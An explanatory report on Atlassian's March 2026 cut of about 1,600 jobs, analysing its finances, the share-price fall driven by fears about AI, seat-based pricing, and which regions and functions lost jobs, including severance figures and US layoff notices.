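# Atlassian's March 2026 layoffs: the jobs cut, the role of AI and the company's finances

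## Atlassian and its earlier job cuts

On 11 March 2026 the software company Atlassian told staff it would cut about 1,600 jobs, roughly 10% of its workforce. In a published memo (Atlassian, 2026), chief executive Mike Cannon-Brookes gave three aims: to pay for more investment in AI and in sales to large organisations, to reach lasting profit sooner under US accounting rules, and to reorganise the company to move faster.

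### What Atlassian sells, and who controls it

Atlassian makes software that teams use to organise their work. Cannon-Brookes and Scott Farquhar founded the company in Sydney in 2002. Its head office is now in San Francisco, and its shares trade on the Nasdaq.

Atlassian's central product, Jira, tracks projects. Software teams use it to list features to build and bugs to fix, assign each one to somebody, and follow it until it is done. Thousands of business teams use Jira in the same way for supply chains, expenses or legal review. Confluence holds shared pages where an organisation writes down its plans, decisions and instructions. Trello is a simpler tool that individuals use to track their own tasks, and Loom records short videos that colleagues can watch instead of meeting.

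Rovo, the AI product, searches a customer's documents, answers questions in a chat window and runs "agents", programs that carry out tasks such as creating a Jira item or sending a message. Jira and Confluence subscriptions include Rovo, so Atlassian earns money from it largely by persuading customers to upgrade to more expensive packages. The products are sold and used together as one platform, which Atlassian calls its "System of Work". In March 2026, Cannon-Brookes said he was reorganising the company around this platform.

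Atlassian had more than 350,000 customers by December 2025. They range from small firms to more than 80% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. About half the users of its main products work outside technical teams, in departments such as finance, marketing and human resources. Atlassian's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) reports revenue of $5.2 billion for the year to June 2025, of which $3.4 billion came from cloud software that Atlassian hosts itself.

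Most of Atlassian's revenue comes from subscriptions, which are priced by the number of users, or "seats". If a seat cost $10 a month, a customer with 500 seats would pay $60,000 a year, and hiring or laying off 50 Jira users would raise or lower that bill by $6,000. Atlassian can also sell the same people more products or more expensive editions, but Joe Binz, then its chief financial officer, put growth in paid seats first among the causes of rising revenue in both quarters of the second half of 2025. The business therefore depends heavily on the size of its customers' workforces.

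More than half of Atlassian's employees worked in research and development in June 2025. In the following quarter the company spent $756 million on research and development and $336 million on marketing and sales. New customers mostly find the products by word of mouth and buy them on the website without a salesperson, and the sales staff concentrate on large organisations that are already customers. More investment in "enterprise sales" therefore expands a part of the company that has long been smaller than research and development.

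Cannon-Brookes and Farquhar, the founders, control Atlassian because they hold nearly all of its Class B shares, which carry ten votes each. The Class A shares that investors trade carry one vote each. At the end of 2025 the company had 170.4 million Class A and 95.1 million Class B shares outstanding, which gave the Class B holders about 85% of the votes on 36% of the shares (Atlassian, 2026). Cannon-Brookes alone owned about 47 million shares in August 2026, according to Country News' *Aussie tech firm's shares soar on outstanding quarter*. Farquhar stepped down as co-chief executive in 2024 but stayed on the board, and Cannon-Brookes has run the company alone since. Unhappy investors could not outvote the founders, but they could sell their shares, and the price fell steeply before the cut.

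### The accounting terms

Atlassian justified the March cut partly in financial terms. Most of the figures below are for October to December 2025, the last quarter Atlassian (2026) reported before the announcement.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal year 2026 (FY26) | The accounting year from 1 July 2025 to 30 June 2026 | The cut of 11 March 2026 fell in the third quarter, Q3, which ran from January to March |
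| GAAP operating margin | Operating profit as a share of revenue under US accounting rules, after stock pay and restructuring charges | A loss of $48 million on revenue of $1,586 million is a margin of -3% |
| Non-GAAP operating margin | The company's own measure, before stock pay, restructuring charges and the amortization of acquired intangible assets | A profit of $430 million on the same revenue is a margin of 27% |
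| Restructuring charge | The one-off cost of a reorganisation, here severance and offices given up | A charge of $55.7 million on revenue of $1,433 million took 4 percentage points off the GAAP margin in July to September 2025 |
| Remaining performance obligations (RPO) | Revenue that customers have contracted for and the company has not yet recognised | One year into a three-year contract worth $3 million, $2 million remains; Atlassian's total was $3.8 billion |
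| Annual recurring revenue (ARR) | Subscription revenue at a given moment, expressed as a yearly rate | A customer paying $100,000 a month has an ARR of $1.2 million |

Stock-based compensation, or pay in company shares, explains most of the gap between the two margins. From July to September 2025, Atlassian made an operating loss of $96.3 million under US accounting rules, a margin of -7% (Atlassian, 2025). Adding back $349.7 million of stock pay, $13.7 million of amortization (the gradual writing-down of assets such as technology acquired with other companies) and the $55.7 million restructuring charge gives a profit of $322.7 million, a margin of 23%.

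Paying employees in shares uses no cash when they receive the shares, but it costs shareholders by reducing their stake in the company, and US accounting rules (GAAP) count it as an expense. Having fewer employees reduces that expense. Once the one-off charge for a job cut has passed, the cut can therefore improve the GAAP margin by more than the non-GAAP margin, which excludes share-based pay. Cannon-Brookes named GAAP profit as an aim.

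### How large the workforce was

Atlassian grew quickly in the three years before the cut. It had about 10,000 employees in early 2023, judging by the percentage it gave for that year's job cuts. Cannon-Brookes and Farquhar thanked more than 12,000 employees in *From the CEOs*, their letter on the year to June 2024. On 30 June 2025 the company had 13,813 full-time employees.

In Atlassian's *TEAM Q1 2026 Shareholder Letter*, Binz reported 14,089 employees at the end of September, an increase of 276. Subtracting 276 gives 13,813, the same number as in the annual report, so the letters and the report appear to count the same people. In Atlassian's *TEAM Q2 2026 Shareholder Letter* (2026), Binz reported 14,626 employees at the end of December, an increase of 537. Some of the 537 joined through acquisitions Atlassian completed that quarter of The Browser Company of New York, which makes web browsers,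 and DX, whose software measures programmers' productivity. Binz attributed the rest mainly to hiring in sales and in research and development, without giving separate numbers.

The December total is well below the workforce of about 16,000 implied by a cut of 1,600 jobs, or 10%. To reach 16,000 by 11 March, Atlassian would have had to add almost 1,400 people in ten weeks, more than in the previous six months, when it had reportedly stopped hiring engineers. A different way of counting might explain part of the gap, since the figure of 13,813 excludes the company's temporary staff and consultants. Rounding is a simpler explanation, since Cannon-Brookes wrote "~10%" and 1,600 jobs are almost 11% of the December total.

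### The cuts of 2023 and 2025

In March 2023 Atlassian cut about 500 jobs, 5% of its staff. In their joint announcement, Cannon-Brookes and Farquhar called it a "rebalancing" and wrote that the decision was "not a reflection of Atlassian's own financial performance", because the company would spend the savings on other roles, chiefly in moving customers to the cloud, in software for IT support desks and in serving large organisations. Recruitment, programme management and the Research & Insights group were among the most affected teams. The company's later growth fits that account fairly well. It had more than 12,000 employees by the middle of 2024, although some of them came from its purchase of Loom.

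The founders also said in 2023 that they were not making a "financially-driven reduction", which they said would be broad, such as 10% off every part of the company. The March 2026 cut was that size, though Atlassian said it had chosen the roles selectively. The company still cited redirecting money to higher priorities, and Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, found the word "rebalance" again in the regulatory filing. But profit, which the founders had expressly ruled out as a motive for the 2023 cut, was now one of the three stated aims.

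The next job cuts were smaller and fell on customer support. In *Atlassian Cuts 1,600 Jobs to Self-Fund AI and Enterprise Push*, an article for an Australian start-up news site, Jones (2026) reported that Atlassian cut 150 customer service and support jobs in July 2025, about 1% of its workforce. Atlassian has since reported heavy use of its own AI in support.

These job losses account for about half of the $55.7 million restructuring charge for July to September 2025. Severance and other termination benefits came to $27.9 million, and stock pay for departing staff to $1.4 million. The remaining $26.4 million was the cost of giving up office space. Atlassian recorded nearly all the severance under "cost of revenue", which includes customer support, and none under research and development or sales. Total headcount still rose that quarter because Atlassian hired engineers and salespeople faster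 than it cut support staff.

Jones lists another 200 jobs cut in Europe in September 2025, but gives no source for the number and does not say which teams lost them. Atlassian attributed the quarter's severance to "reducing capacity in its customer support organization" but did not say how many jobs it cut.

The size of the 2025 charge allows an indirect check on the figure of 200 further job losses in Europe. The $27.9 million works out at about $186,000 each for 150 people, a great deal for support staff, or about $80,000 each for 350. The severance payments that James Chuong, Binz's successor, set out in Atlassian's *TEAM Q3 2026 Shareholder Letter* (2026) add up to $170 million for the March 2026 cut, or roughly $106,000 for each of the 1,600 jobs. The 2025 charge therefore looks too large for 150 support workers alone, and further losses in Europe would help to explain it. Binz's remark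 that higher severance payments had reduced cash flow in October to December would also fit departures late in the previous quarter. The figure of 200 is plausible, but it rests on a single article, and none of this confirms it because severance varies widely with country, seniority and length of service.

### The reported hiring freeze

Headcount seems to have stopped growing early in 2026. HRD's *Atlassian freezes hiring for engineers*, a trade-press account of an Australian Financial Review story, reported that Atlassian had paused recruitment of engineers and people in related roles, and had allegedly withdrawn some verbal job offers. The company denied withdrawing offers and did not confirm a formal freeze. The article probably dates from between 5 February and the March cut, because it cites the December-quarter loss, which Atlassian published on 5 February, and does not mention the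 cut.

Some of the evidence came from anonymous posts on Blind, a website for employees. One person wrote that a role had been "cancelled due to the freeze". Another described a "partial freeze", saying Atlassian was still recruiting for sales and very selectively elsewhere. HRD found fewer than ten engineering vacancies on Atlassian's careers page, very few for a company with more than half its staff in research and development.

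Chuong's letter of 30 April partly supports the anonymous accounts. Chuong listed "moderation in the pace of hiring" among the reasons the non-GAAP margin for January to March had beaten expectations, separately from the savings from the job cuts. This confirms that hiring slowed, but not that there was a formal freeze or exactly when it began. If the accounts are right about sales, Atlassian was already favouring salespeople over engineers some weeks before Cannon-Brookes announced the cut.

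## Why a growing company was under pressure

Atlassian's sales were growing quickly when it cut the 1,600 jobs, but it was still making a loss, mainly because it paid its staff partly in shares. Its share price had also more than halved in ten weeks as investors came to fear what AI would do to software companies.

### Strong sales in late 2025

Atlassian reported revenue of $1,586 million for October to December 2025, 23% more than a year earlier. Cloud revenue rose 26% to $1,067 million, passing $1 billion in a quarter for the first time. Remaining performance obligations (RPO), which are contracted revenue not yet recognized, rose 44% to $3,814 million. The company still made a net loss of $42.6 million, up from $38.2 million a year earlier.

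Some of this growth came from longer contracts rather than new demand. A customer paying $1 million a year adds $3 million to RPO by signing for three years, compared with $1 million by signing for one. Large customers were signing more multi-year deals, and the part of RPO due within 12 months grew by 30%.

Some of the cloud growth also came from existing customers who moved from Data Center, the version of the software run on customers' own servers, which Atlassian plans to retire by 2029. On a call with analysts on 5 February, Binz said these moves had added a "mid-to-high single-digit" number of percentage points to cloud growth (Atlassian, 2026). The purchase of DX added about 0.75 points. Without either, cloud revenue would still have grown by roughly 16% to 20%.

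Operating expenses grew 25%, slightly faster than revenue. Spending on research and development rose 22% to $826 million, or 52% of revenue, and spending on marketing and sales rose 38% to $376 million. The cost of revenue, which includes hosting and customer support, rose only 7%, so total costs grew a little more slowly than revenue. Atlassian warned in its *Form 10-Q*, a quarterly report to the US securities regulator, that it might have to reduce other spending, such as research and development, to pay for a larger sales force. Management had evidently considered this trade-off, but the warning does not show that it was already planning job cuts, because companies list many risks that never materialise.

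### From a $430 million profit to a $43 million loss

The table uses Atlassian's filed figures to go from the quarter's non-GAAP operating profit to its net loss. Some totals differ by 0.1 because of rounding.

| Line | $ million |
|---|---|
| Non-GAAP operating profit | 430.2 |
| Stock-based compensation | -452.6 |
| Amortization of acquired intangible assets | -25.4 |
| **GAAP operating loss** | **-47.7** |
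| Other expenses, net | -13.6 |
| Interest income | +18.1 |
| Interest expense | -12.5 |
| **Loss before tax** | **-55.8** |
| Tax benefit | +13.1 |
| **Net loss** | **-42.6** |

Stock-based compensation was 29% of revenue and exceeded Atlassian's non-GAAP profit. Without it, the company would have made a GAAP operating profit of about $405 million. Research and development staff accounted for $324.9 million of the compensation, or 72%, so cutting engineering jobs would reduce the expense fastest.

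The fall in the share price did little to lower this cost. A company sets the cost of a share award at the price on the day it grants the award, then spreads that cost over the period the employee must stay to receive the shares. At the end of December, the shares Atlassian's staff had yet to receive had an average grant value of $177.56 each. At a market price of $73, employees would receive less than half that value, but the company would still record the original cost. It had $3.3 billion of these costs left to record, more than seven quarters of stock pay at the late-2025 rate. Employees who leave early generally forfeit the shares they are still owed, and the company then stops recording their cost.

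When the share price falls, new stock awards also dilute existing shareholders more. To give an engineer $100,000 in shares, Atlassian would have needed about 620 shares at the December price of $162 and about 1,370 at $73.

The pressure on Atlassian to make a profit came from its shareholders, not its lenders. The company was not in danger of running out of money. Its operations brought in $178 million of cash during the quarter, it held $1.6 billion in cash and securities, and its $1 billion of bonds was not due for repayment until 2029 and 2034. Free cash flow, the cash left after spending on equipment and buildings, fell by half from a year earlier to $169 million, which Atlassian attributed mainly to the timing of customers' payments and taxes.

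### The last annual profit

Press reports disagree about how long Atlassian has been losing money. The Next Web's *Atlassian is cutting 1,600 jobs and replacing its CTO* (2026) describes the company as unprofitable since 2017. Atlassian's accounts show that its last annual profit was for the year to June 2016, when it reported net income of $4.4 million under the international accounting rules it then used (Atlassian, 2016). That profit depended on a tax benefit of $9.3 million, because the business made an operating loss of $5.9 million. The last annual operating profit in these accounts was $1.7 million, for the year to June 2015.

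Atlassian lost $42.5 million in the year to June 2017 (Atlassian, 2017), so The Next Web's date is right if it refers to fiscal year 2017, which began in July 2016. Much larger losses followed as the company grew, including $257 million in the year to June 2025, according to Country News. AP's *Atlassian* (2026) reported a loss of $53.8 million for fiscal year 2026.

Atlassian acknowledged in its list of risks that it had not been profitable under US accounting rules (GAAP), particularly because of stock-based compensation. Cannon-Brookes made lasting GAAP profit an aim of the March cut, though the company had never achieved a GAAP profit over a full year.

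### The purchases of DX and The Browser Company

Atlassian made the target harder to reach by buying two companies in the autumn of 2025. On 20 October it completed its purchase of The Browser Company, for an announced price of $610 million. That company's browser is meant for office workers who spend their day in online software, and Atlassian wanted to adapt it for work with AI. On 10 November Atlassian completed its purchase of DX, whose software measures programmers' productivity, for about $1 billion.

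According to the quarterly filing, Atlassian paid $720.4 million in cash for DX and promised key employees $201.8 million in shares and $38.9 million in deferred cash if they stayed. The Browser Company cost $488.3 million, nearly all in cash, plus $105.2 million in share awards for its employees. The totals, $961 million for DX and $594 million for The Browser Company, are close to the announced prices.

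Atlassian's cash fell from $2.5 billion at the end of June to less than $1.2 billion at the end of December. The company spent $1.2 billion on acquisitions and also bought back shares. Interest income fell to $18.1 million in the quarter, from $25.6 million a year before, because cash balances were smaller. Amortization nearly doubled, from $13.9 million to $25.4 million, as Atlassian began expensing the technology and brands it had bought. The $307 million of share awards will add to stock-based compensation as employees earn them.

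All these effects lower GAAP profit, but the non-GAAP operating margin excludes the amortization and share awards. Atlassian did not yet consider either company's revenue contribution material, and management expected DX to reduce even the non-GAAP margin slightly in FY26. The deals also left less cash for the further AI investment that the March cut was partly meant to fund.

### The collapse of the share price

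Atlassian's shares were worth about $203 at the end of June 2025 and $162 at the end of December, judging by the value Atlassian put on its employees' outstanding share awards. By the evening of 12 March 2026, the day after the announcement, they had fallen to about $73. CRN's *Atlassian Plans 1,600 Layoffs With Savings Shift To AI, Enterprise Sales* puts the drop since the start of the year at about 53%. The prices above give 55%, but the shares were moving that day and the two figures may come from different hours.

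Atlassian's share price had begun falling long before the layoffs. The Next Web reported that the shares lost about a third of their value in 2025 and were more than 84% below their 2021 peak, which implies a peak above $450. Investors had bought heavily into online software for teams during the pandemic.

Atlassian had about 264 million shares outstanding, which made it worth roughly $43 billion at the end of 2025 and $19 billion on 12 March. Its value fell from almost seven times annual revenue to about three times, based on the December quarter's sales over a full year.

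Most of this fall came before the job cuts, and weak results did not cause it. During the February call, Gregg Moskowitz, an analyst at the bank Mizuho, said the shares were down almost 40% in five weeks without any news specific to Atlassian. The company had just reported a strong quarter and raised its revenue forecast, yet he said the shares were set to drop another 10%.

### Why investors sold software shares

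Shares in other software companies were falling too. Keith Bachman, an analyst at BMO, said on the same call that shares in ServiceNow, which sells rival software for IT support desks, went down "almost every day". Traders called the sell-off the "SaaSpocalypse", after "software as a service" (SaaS), the industry's term for online software sold by subscription. CRN linked investors' doubts to new products from Anthropic and OpenAI.

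One fear was that AI agents would replace Atlassian's software. If an agent could take a team's instructions, do some of the tasks and keep track of the rest, the team might stop paying for Jira. Moskowitz asked about Cowork, an Anthropic product whose new plug-ins seemed able to automate some of what people do in Jira. Customers might also build their own tools, because AI makes writing software cheaper. Atlassian said in its filing that some large organisations had already chosen to develop or acquire their own tools, though it did not attribute this to AI.

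The other fear is seat compression. If AI lets a customer do the same work with fewer employees, the customer needs fewer seats. Atlassian then loses revenue even if the remaining employees use its products, such as Jira, as much as ever.

The table uses the example of a customer with 1,000 seats at an illustrative price of $10 a month each. It shows how the customer's bill would change if AI allowed it to cut 150 of those users' jobs, and how Atlassian might make up the loss.

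| Situation | Seats | Monthly price per seat | Yearly bill | Share of original bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the job cuts | 1,000 | $10.00 | $120,000 | 100% |
| 150 users lose their jobs | 850 | $10.00 | $102,000 | 85% |
| 150 users lose their jobs, but 400 people in finance and HR start using Jira | 1,250 | $10.00 | $150,000 | 125% |
| 150 users lose their jobs, but the customer buys a more expensive edition | 850 | $14.50 | $147,900 | 123% |

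If nothing else changes, Atlassian would have to charge about 18% more per seat to keep the customer's bill at $120,000. It could instead find new users or sell better packages, but both have limits. Once every employee at the customer has a seat, further job cuts can only reduce the number of seats.

Investors pay for many years of expected growth, so doubts about the distant future can halve a share price even while sales are rising. Sales that grow 20% a year are about six times as large after ten years, compared with only 2.6 times at 10% a year. An investor who switches from the first forecast to the second will pay far less for the shares.

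### Management's reply

Cannon-Brookes argued that investors were wrong about AI. "I'm convinced AI is great for Atlassian", he wrote in the February letter to shareholders, adding that others "think software is dead". His main evidence on seats was net revenue retention, which compares what a group of customers pays now with what the same group paid a year earlier. The rate accounts for customers who cut back or left, and excludes new ones. It was above 120% and had risen for three quarters in a row. For every $100 a month the group paid at the end of 2024, it paid more than $120 a month at the end of 2025.

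Binz said that seat growth was "broad-based" across technical and other staff, and that its rate had been stable for four to six quarters. Seat growth had also exceeded the company's expectations in the latest quarter. Together with the retention rate, this makes it unlikely that customers as a whole were already cutting seats.

It does not rule out seat compression among established users, because net revenue retention combines seats, prices, upgrades and additional products. In the table above, the customer that cuts 150 users and adds 400 elsewhere has a retention rate of 125%. The customer that cuts 150 users and buys a more expensive edition has a rate of 123%, with 15% fewer seats. Atlassian attributed its growth in subscription revenue to both new seats and price increases, but did not say how much came from each.

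Customers moving from Data Center to the cloud may also have raised the rate. The shareholder letter presents the rate as a cloud figure, although Cannon-Brookes said on the call that it covered Data Center too. If it covers only the cloud, an existing cloud customer that moves another 500 people over from its own servers will raise the rate even though its total number of users stays the same.

Atlassian also sells a bundle, the Teamwork Collection, that combines Jira, Confluence, Loom and Rovo. It passed one million seats in under nine months, and customers who bought it increased their seat counts by more than 10%. But Cannon-Brookes explained that the bundle gives a customer the same number of seats for each product. A company with 1,000 Jira users and 700 Confluence users would get 1,000 seats of each. Some of the increase may therefore come from the packaging rather than from more people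 using the software.

Bachman asked the most direct question about seat compression. He wanted to know whether customers of Jira Service Management, Atlassian's product for support desks, were using fewer seats for the same work, leaving aside new customers and new uses. Cannon-Brookes replied that Atlassian was "certainly seeing efficiencies" at some customers, then turned to the product's growth in HR and finance departments. He gave no number, but this was close to conceding that some established users needed fewer seats. Customers were also adopting agents fastest in support desks, which accounted for more than 40% of the automated workflows with agents that customers had built in the previous six months.

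Management said that Jira customers who used AI coding tools created about 5% more tasks, had 5% more monthly users and added seats 5% faster than customers who didn't use them. Koji Ikeda of Bank of America asked how such small differences fitted with claims that the tools made developers 30% more efficient. Cannon-Brookes answered that writing code takes up only 20% to 30% of a developer's job, and that faster teams think of more things to build. More software brings more security checks, maintenance and coordination, all of which people record in Jira.

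That argument is plausible, but the comparison is weak evidence for it. Cannon-Brookes himself said that companies using AI coding tools tend to be growing, and growing companies would probably buy more seats anyway. A better test would follow similar companies before and after they adopted the tools.

Management had less evidence against the fear that agents would replace Jira. Cannon-Brookes called Anthropic a partner and said that Cowork already drew on the information customers keep in Atlassian's products. He also expected people to remain involved in approving and coordinating work. But a customer whose agents do most of the work in Jira may need fewer human users, and he did not say how Atlassian would charge in that case. He defended per-seat pricing as predictable for customers and noted that the company already charges for some AI use above set limits.

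These figures describe the recent past, while investors were worried about the years ahead. Even RPO mostly covers the next year. Atlassian expected to recognise 71% of it within 12 months, leaving about $1.1 billion for later years, less than a fifth of a year's revenue. Most customers were on monthly or annual terms, so they could reduce their seats fairly soon.

### What analysts asked for

The 11 analysts who spoke on the February call wanted to know whether growth would last. Several asked about seats, pricing or competition from AI, but none asked about GAAP profit, stock-based compensation or the size of the workforce. Karl Keirstead of UBS asked whether cloud sales could grow fast enough to offset an expected slump in Data Center revenue in the following fiscal year. Binz stood by the company's fiscal year 2027 targets of more than 20% annual growth and a non-GAAP operating margin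 of more than 25%.

But Atlassian was already planning to restrain costs. In the letter published the same day, it told shareholders that spending would grow a little more slowly in the first half of 2026 as it moderated "headcount growth". Its stated plan at that point was to hire fewer people rather than cut a tenth of its staff. It forecast a GAAP operating margin of about -3% for FY26.

According to CRN, the investment bank William Blair wrote on 12 March, after the announcement, that investors had been seeking greater profits from Atlassian now that it was a large, established business. The bank still believed the company could grow by more than 20% a year for the next couple of years, and it expected other software companies to restructure as well.

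## Which jobs were cut and how they were chosen

Research and development lost more than 900 of the 1,600 jobs, which was close to its share of the workforce. Australia lost about 480, well above its share. Cannon-Brookes described the principles Atlassian had used to choose whom to lay off, but he did not name the teams that lost the most jobs.

### Where the jobs were

An Atlassian spokesperson gave the regional percentages to LeadDev, a trade publication for software engineers, which published them in *Atlassian cuts 1,600 jobs as AI reshapes tech skills* (2026). The approximate numbers below are those percentages of 1,600 jobs.

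| Region | Share of the cut | Jobs |
|---|---|---|
| North America | 40% | 640 |
| Australia | 30% | 480 |
| India | 16% | 250 |
| Japan, the Philippines, Europe, the Middle East and Africa | 14% | 230 |

These were the numbers Atlassian planned in March. The company told the US securities regulator in its *Form 8-K* (2026) that job losses in each country were subject to local law and consultation, so the final numbers could differ.

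Atlassian's employees in Australia were considerably more likely to lose their jobs than those elsewhere. The company cut about 14% of its roughly 3,500 Australian staff. The other 1,120 cuts were among about 11,100 employees abroad, or 10%, based on the company's December headcount. If the total workforce was closer to the 16,000 implied by Cannon-Brookes's "~10%", the rate outside Australia was about 9%.

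In an early Australian report, *Atlassian to cut 1600 jobs*, Richardson (2026) wrote that the cut was thought to affect "up to 30 per cent" of local employees. That would be about 1,050 people, almost two-thirds of the worldwide total, which is far too high to be consistent with the spokesperson's figures. Richardson probably mistook Australia's share of the job losses for the share of Australian staff who lost their jobs.

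Atlassian did not explain why Australia fared worse. Its Australian offices may employ an unusually high share of engineers, or may have had more of the roles that the reorganisation made redundant. Both explanations are guesses without a breakdown by both country and function.

### Whether engineers were hit harder

The Next Web, citing the news site Implicator.ai, reported that more than 900 of the jobs cut were in research and development, which is at least 56% of the total. Research and development staff made up more than half of Atlassian's employees in June 2025, but without a more exact share, it is unclear whether they were more likely to lose their jobs than other employees.

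The table uses three possible values for the share of Atlassian's 14,626 employees in December who worked in research and development. It assumes exactly 900 of the job losses were in research and development and 700 elsewhere.

| R&D share of all staff | R&D staff losing their jobs | Other staff losing their jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.3% | 9.6% |
| 55% | 11.2% | 10.6% |
| 60% | 10.3% | 12.0% |

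The two rates are equal if research and development makes up about 56% of staff. If its true share was just over half, research and development staff lost their jobs at a somewhat higher rate than everyone else. The gap would be wider if well over 900 of the jobs cut were in research and development. With 950, the rates in the top row would be about 13% and 9%.

"Research and development" also covers more than programmers. LeadDev describes this group, which makes up over half of Atlassian's staff, as software engineering and design, and it normally includes product managers too. The 900 jobs may therefore not all have been programming jobs.

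### Severance by function

Atlassian's accounts provide a separate check on which jobs were cut, because the company splits its severance costs by function. The quarterly report for March 2026 gives the split for nine months, which also covers the support jobs cut in July 2025. Atlassian recorded no restructuring charge from October to December, so subtracting the July to September figures leaves the cost of the March cut.

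The result is about $105 million of severance for research and development and about $17 million for cost of revenue. Total severance was about $170 million, which leaves roughly $48 million for marketing, sales and administration together.

| Function | Severance, $ million | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 105 | 62% |
| Cost of revenue, including support | 17 | 10% |
| Marketing, sales and administration | 48 | 28% |
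| **Total** | **170** | **100%** |

Research and development accounted for 62% of the severance but, according to press reports, only about 56% of the job losses. Both figures can be right because severance depends on pay and length of service as well as the number of people. Atlassian offered at least 16 weeks' pay, plus a week for each year of service. A hypothetical engineer with a salary of $200,000 and 16 years at the company would receive 32 weeks' pay, or about $123,000. That is about five times the $24,000 that a support worker with a salary of $70,000 and two years' service would receive for 18 weeks. Notice periods and benefits, which also count towards the total, vary by country.

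If 900 of the jobs cut were in research and development, severance averaged about $117,000 for each of them and $93,000 for each of the other 700. Some difference is expected because research and development staff were better paid. In the last quarter of 2025, they received 72% of the company's stock-based compensation, though they were probably not much more than half of the workforce. They would have received a disproportionate share of severance even if Atlassian had cut every department equally. The accounts therefore support the report that most of the jobs cut were in research and development, but they do not show that Atlassian singled engineers out.

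Customer support was less affected than in 2025. Total severance in March was six times as large as in July to September 2025, when nearly all of it went to support staff, but only $17 million of the March total was recorded under cost of revenue, which includes support staff. That would cover severance for about 160 people at the overall average of $106,000 each, or about 210 at $80,000. Some of them may have worked on Atlassian's cloud hosting rather than in support.

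The remaining $48 million is harder to interpret because it combines salespeople with marketing, finance, legal and HR staff. Atlassian wanted to spend more on selling to large organisations, but the figure doesn't show whether it was also dismissing salespeople. At the overall average per job, $48 million would cover about 450 jobs.

### What the American layoff notices add

US employers must notify state authorities of large layoffs under the Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act and similar state laws. The notices are useful because they come from the employer and, unlike the regional percentages, can give some idea of which jobs the laid-off workers held.

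Atlassian notified Washington state that it was laying off 63 people. About half worked in engineering or data science, GeekWire reported, and nearly all worked remotely, although Atlassian had opened an office in Bellevue in 2024.

Atlassian reported 252 layoffs in California. About 100 were engineering jobs and others were in data science, design and product management, according to SFGATE's account as summarised in Briefly's *Tech CEO extremely apologetic as he lays off 252 California workers*. Engineers therefore made up about 40% of the Californian total. Including the other three occupations, most of which Atlassian would probably class as research and development, would bring the share closer to the worldwide figure, but the summary gives no numbers for them.

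If engineers made up 40% of the job losses everywhere, they would account for about 640 of the 1,600. This is only a rough estimate, because Atlassian's head office is in California and the mix of jobs there may differ from that in Sydney or Bengaluru.

Reports differ on where the 252 employees cut in California worked. Hoodline's *AI Bet Jolts Downtown* (2026) describes all of them as employees at the San Francisco headquarters. LayoffTracker's *Atlassian US Inc*, which reproduces details of the notice, lists the office at 350 Bush Street as the location. But according to Briefly, most of them worked remotely. The company seems to have reported remote workers under its head-office address, in which case far fewer than 252 of them worked in downtown San Francisco.

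The two notices cover 315 people, about half of the 640 job losses in North America. Some of the rest were in Canada. According to the law firm page stlawyers.ca, which cites LinkedIn, Atlassian had more than 280 employees there, but it was unclear how many lost their jobs. At the company-wide rate, Canada would have lost around 30 jobs, which would leave almost 300 in other American states.

WARN Firehose's *Atlassian Layoffs & WARN Notices* lists no 2026 notices for Texas or New York. It does list 101 Atlassian layoffs in Austin, Texas, without a date. These must be from an earlier year, because the database counts only two notices for 2026, covering 315 workers in total, and those are the Californian and Washington notices. Atlassian may still have cut jobs in Texas or New York. WARN rules apply only above certain numbers of job losses, usually at a single site, and a company with many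 remote workers can lay off small groups in many states without reaching those numbers.

### How Atlassian chose people

Cannon-Brookes called the selection "thoughtful and incredibly thorough". In the memo attached to the regulatory filing, he wrote that company-wide principles and a disparate impact analysis had guided it. He said Atlassian had made some structural changes and tried to keep people with the skills for an "AI-first company", including strong performers, graduates and people with transferable skills. The company said more than 100 staff took part in the process.

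A structural change removes a role regardless of who holds it, so an excellent engineer could lose their job if Atlassian closed their team because another was building much the same thing. If a team was to shrink from 12 engineers to nine, managers had to compare its members, and performance and skills would matter. Cannon-Brookes did not say how many of the 1,600 jobs were cut for each reason.

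The disparate impact analysis is a statistical check of the layoff list. It tests whether rules that look neutral would harm one group, such as women or workers over 40, more than others. Employers in the United States often run one before a large layoff because a rule can be unlawful there even if nobody meant to discriminate.

Suppose a department has 600 men and 400 women, and its managers propose to dismiss 48 of the men (8%) and 52 of the women (13%). If the choices had nothing to do with sex, a gap that large would arise by chance only about once in a hundred times. The employer would then look for the cause. It might find that most of the women on the list worked in a team it was closing for sound business reasons. Or it might find that managers had given poor ratings to people who had recently taken parental leave, and change the list.

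Such a check can reveal a pattern across hundreds of people, but it cannot show that any one person was chosen fairly. Its value also depends on which groups the company compares and what it does if it finds a gap. Cannon-Brookes described neither, so outsiders cannot judge how much the analysis changed the selections.

The preference for graduates needs checking because most recent graduates are young, so protecting them shifts more of the cut onto older and longer-serving staff. Atlassian may have had a good reason for it, such as keeping a supply of future senior engineers or people already used to working with AI. Graduates also cost less to employ. Whatever the motive, the policy does not fit well with the idea that Atlassian was mainly removing junior work that AI could now do.

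Some long-serving employees lost their jobs. In a LinkedIn post quoted in Capital Brief's *‘Morale is in the toilet’*, one engineer wrote "So that's how 16 years ends", with "a morning email" instead of a party. It is not clear from the post how managers rated the engineer or whether the whole team was cut, and one case is little evidence of how Atlassian treated experienced staff in general. Colleagues could still easily see the dismissal as inconsistent with a promise to keep strong performers and transferable skills.

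The reference to strong performers caused particular resentment. Many employees were hurt more by the suggestion that performance had played a part than by the job cuts themselves, according to Capital Brief's *‘I’m in absolute shock’*. Staff took the reference to mean that the people Atlassian dismissed were not strong performers, the publication reported.

Cannon-Brookes wrote that strong performers were one of several groups the company had tried to keep, and the structural changes could remove good people along with their roles, so being laid off did not strictly imply poor performance. But he gave the people leaving no way to show which reason applied to them. Someone whose team had closed had to look for work after the company had publicly said it favoured its better employees.

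When Atlassian announced job cuts in 2023, the founders named the teams that would lose the most people and told those leaving that the choices did not reflect their work (Atlassian, 2023). Recruiters who lost their jobs had a published explanation, which was that the company was hiring less and needed fewer of them. Engineers laid off in 2026, by contrast, had only the general principles to explain why they were chosen.

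The results may also have been uneven because more than 100 staff, working across many countries and functions, had to decide what counted as a transferable skill or as useful to an AI-first company. Common principles and a central check would reduce the differences between their decisions but not remove them. One engineer could then lose their job while another with a similar record kept theirs, because the second had a more flexible manager or worked in a part of the company that had to find less in savings.

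### The change of technology chief

The reorganisation also changed the leadership of research and development. Atlassian announced on 11 March that Rajeev Rajan, its chief technology officer (CTO), would step down at the end of the month after almost four years. Rajan had been a vice-president of engineering at Meta, where he led its Pacific Northwest engineering hub, and before that had spent more than two decades at Microsoft.

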